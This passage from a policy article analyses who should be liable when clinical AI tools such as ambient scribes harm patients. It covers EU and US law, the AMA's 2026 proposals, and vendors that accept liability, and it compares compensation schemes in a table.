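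Article 25 can also move responsibility to the hospital. Anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's legal duties. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to diagnose patients could take on these duties. The original maker must then cooperate with the hospital, unless it had clearly ruled out that kind of change. Model vendors' terms against medical use may therefore protect them in Europe as well.

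These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. In April 2026, Agkatsev and colleagues gave August 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems. By November, Santangelo and colleagues gave August 2028 for AI medical devices. Once the rules apply, hospitals using such a device must also assign a trained person to oversee it, tell patients about its use, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' abilities and limits for the companies that build on them.

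The AI Act gives patients no right to compensation, but it could help their lawsuits. If a device violated one of the act's safety requirements and the patient suffered the kind of harm the requirement was meant to prevent, the court would presume the device was defective.

### Patient data under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the hospital is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The integrator is a processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between them, much like a BAA, but it gives the hospital more control over subcontractors. The integrator cannot hire another processor without the hospital's written authorization, whereas under HIPAA the hospital may never learn who the subcontractors are. The hospital can authorize other processors in general terms in advance,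 but the integrator must then tell the hospital about each new one so that it can object.

Under the GDPR, the integrator stays fully liable to the hospital if the model vendor mishandles transcripts. HIPAA makes the integrator responsible for an independent vendor's violation mainly if the integrator knew of a pattern of violations and did nothing. The GDPR also sets faster deadlines for reporting breaches than HIPAA does. The integrator, as processor, must tell the hospital, as controller, about a breach without undue delay, and the hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

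A vendor that decides by itself to train on transcripts becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. This is difficult with health data, because the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or the provision of care. As in the United States, the law does not cover data that no longer identifies anyone. But the GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so deleting those identifiers would not by itself make the woman's transcript anonymous.

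Patients can sue under the GDPR, and any controller or processor responsible for the damage can be held liable for the full amount. In a 2023 case over a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can count as damage. An American patient in the same position would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require after *TransUnion*. European awards for distress alone are often small, so the right is worth most in large group actions.

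### What the American Medical Association wants

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the brief as building on the association's earlier guidance for organizations that use AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from faulty tools when they have so little control over how companies build and install them.

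The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Limiting these clauses would change who ultimately pays but would not affect patients' claims.

In November, the AMA adopted a policy asking for federal and state laws to carry out these ideas. Bettelheim reports four main requests:

- Physicians who use an AI product as intended should not be liable if it injures a patient.
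- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.
- They should also have to disclose their products' limits and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular product should be responsible for its harmful errors.

The AMA's case is strongest when the doctor cannot check the tool. One of its examples is a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The AMA argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that the party best placed to reduce the risk is often not the physician.

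For ambient scribes, the dispute would be about the words "as intended." Every scribe vendor intends the doctor to read the draft. If a doctor who misses an allergy error in the draft has not used the scribe as intended, the shield protects almost no one who needs it. If a quick glance counts as intended use, doctors have less reason to read carefully. A legislature could avoid this by shielding doctors only from liability for errors that a reasonable check would not have caught. That would be close to existing negligence law, although it might give doctors more confidence that a jury would apply that standard.

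The rule on mandatory tools has a clearer rationale, because an organization that removes the doctor's choice has taken over the decision. The AMA has held this view for years, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* lists liability for mandatory AI among the association's earlier recommendations. But "required" is hard to define. A hospital might call an AI scribe optional while scheduling so many patients that doctors couldn't finish their notes without it.

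The AMA represents physicians, so its proposals would reduce their liability. It also opposed the section on clinical algorithms in the federal anti-discrimination rule.

### Hospitals, device makers and AI labs

Hospitals agree with the AMA that developers should do more, including most of the monitoring, but the AMA's policy would make hospitals liable for errors in tools they require. A hospital could object that requiring one well-tested AI scribe is safer than letting each doctor choose, and that this liability would discourage hospitals from doing so.

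The conflict is sharper over AI agents, which act with little supervision. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will control the agents and answer for them. He said hospitals worry about agents acting outside their protected systems and exposing patients' data, and that for now the health system is responsible.

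The dispute is as much about control as money. A hospital that is liable for an agent will want to limit what the agent can do, see its logs and be able to stop it, while a lab that is liable will want to restrict where hospitals use it. Under the model vendors' standard terms, a hospital can be liable for an agent without having much control over it. Anderson's coalition includes both health systems and technology companies, so he is not speaking only for hospitals, but Tanner's article does not include a reply from the labs.

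AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring duties and wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. Both positions concern regulation rather than compensation for patients, so a lawmaker could accept them and still make device makers strictly liable. Lighter regulation might even strengthen the case for generous compensation when patients are injured.

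### Companies that accept liability

A few companies have volunteered to take responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, sells software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 the software became the first AI system the FDA authorized to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes and the software analyzes the images, then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

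The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it according to its label. It could hardly sell the software otherwise, because family doctors who cannot read retinal photographs would not want to be liable for the results. Insurers can price the risk because the software performs one task with a known error rate. In the trial behind its authorization, which enrolled 900 patients in primary care clinics, it detected about 87% of those with disease that needed referral. No published court decision appears to have tested the company's promise.

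Doctronic, an AI company, went further by automating a decision about treatment. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let it test software that renews prescriptions for common drugs for chronic conditions, excluding controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that the software can renew routine prescriptions by itself. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the service. Anderson told Tanner's audience that this might be a sign that more technology companies will accept shared liability, and that Utah was considering shared liability more widely.

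Few results are available so far. Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans agreed with those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement in urgent care is weak evidence that the software will notice when a patient should no longer take a drug. Even if doctors found no errors in the first 250 renewals of a drug class, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. Doctronic was still testing the service in late October 2026.

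Some physicians oppose using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in March calls for the association to draft model laws against the practice, and cites Doctronic. Such laws would keep a doctor responsible for each prescription, which is in tension with the association's wish to reduce doctors' liability for AI.

Both companies replaced the doctor's judgment on a narrow task. A scribe company could make a similar promise about its notes, but it would have to cover errors in notes on any conversation about any illness, whether or not the doctor had checked them.

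### Treating the whole chain as one defendant

Under common enterprise liability, a court treats companies that work together on a product as a single defendant. The law professor David Vladeck proposed it for self-driving cars in 2014, borrowing from consumer protection law, where regulators can hold a group of linked companies responsible for a joint fraud. A patient has to prove that the companies' product was defective and injured her, but not which company caused the defect. Joint and several liability, by contrast, applies only after she has proved a case against each company.

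California's supreme court took a similar approach in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had harmed him. The court let him sue all of them and required each to explain what had happened. The woman with the missing allergy is in much the same position because only the companies have the records.

The companies would then divide the cost by contract or in a separate proceeding. They are better equipped than the patient to trace the fault. Each would have a reason to keep records that clear it of blame and to check its partners before joining the chain.

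Supporters of common enterprise liability have to explain which parties would share it. It would be hard to justify including an internet provider, or the volunteers who published a speech model. Including the hospital would help the patient but might make the hospital pay first every time. The companies are also less connected than the phrase "common enterprise" suggests, because a model vendor may not know which hospitals use its model.

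Equal division could also weaken incentives. Suppose an integrator could prevent $3 million in injuries by spending $1 million on better checks. It would spend the money if it bore the whole loss, but if it split the loss equally with four other companies, it would save only $600,000 and might not. Dividing the loss by fault avoids this problem, but then someone has to trace who was at fault, a task the scheme spared the patient.

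### What the injured woman would receive

The $3 million example shows how much these schemes differ. Suppose the state makes each party pay only its own share, and the model vendor still cannot be made to pay. Of the 50 percentage points of fault assigned to the hospital and its doctor, suppose 40 were for signing the draft.

| Scheme | Woman receives | Hospital and doctor bear | Integrator bears |
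|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| Shield for the doctor; nobody takes over the doctor's share | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Shield for the doctor; integrator takes over the doctor's share | $2.4 million | $300,000 | $2.1 million |
| Rules like the EU directive's | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Integrator accepts all liability | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |
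| Common enterprise, divided by fault | $3 million | $1,875,000 | $1,125,000 |

The second row assumes that the shield also ends the hospital's vicarious liability for the doctor. It shows the main danger in the AMA's request, which is that protecting the doctor without making someone else liable could halve the patient's compensation. The fourth row assumes that the integrator can recover the hospital's half under national law. A real European award would usually be smaller, partly because public health systems pay for much of the patient's later care.

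Every row also holds only if the integrator can pay. A small company could not pay $3 million, so strict liability without compulsory insurance might give the woman a judgment she cannot collect. The AMA's insurance requirement addresses this, but insurers that are adding AI exclusions may not sell cover that small companies can afford. The EU directive does not require companies to carry insurance.

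### Whether the party that could prevent the error pays

The integrator can test its software on allergies, add a confirmation step and refuse a bad update, and making it pay for a faulty scribe gives it a reason to do so. The EU directive gives it a stronger reason than current American law, under which the integrator can often defend itself by citing the doctor's signature.

The directive is less effective against the model vendor. It forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, but generally leaves them free to limit what they owe each other. An integrator that has paid a patient could still have its claim against the vendor capped at a year's fees. To protect start-ups, the directive also lets an integrator waive its claims against very small software suppliers. The AMA's limits on indemnity clauses would partly address this problem, but probably would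 not remove the caps.

The main objection to making the developer pay for everything is that the doctor can also prevent some errors. Digital Diagnostics can sensibly accept all liability because no doctor checks its result. With an AI scribe, the sensible division of liability depends on whether the doctor could have caught the error.

### Whether useful software still reaches clinics

Suppliers have withdrawn from medicine over liability before. DuPont won the lawsuits over the Teflon in jaw implants, but it reportedly spent tens of millions of dollars defending a material that had earned it a few cents per implant. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects most suppliers of raw materials and parts for implants from suits over the finished product. A model vendor that earns cents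 per note could keep its models out of health care for the same reason.

Present law has not kept AI out of clinics. The AMA told the White House that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, but its own survey suggests that many have adopted it. *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the average number of uses per physician has more than doubled since 2023, to 2.3. Some of these uses, such as looking up research, carry little risk, so the figures are weaker evidence about the adoption of tools that make decisions.

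How much a stricter rule would raise prices depends on how often notes lead to injuries, which nobody has measured well. If one note in 10 million led to a $3 million award, full liability would cost the integrator 30 cents per note. At one in a million, it would cost $3 per note, which might be more than some clinics would pay. Hospitals, doctors and patients already bear these losses in some form, so a higher price would partly reflect existing costs that don't appear on the software bill.
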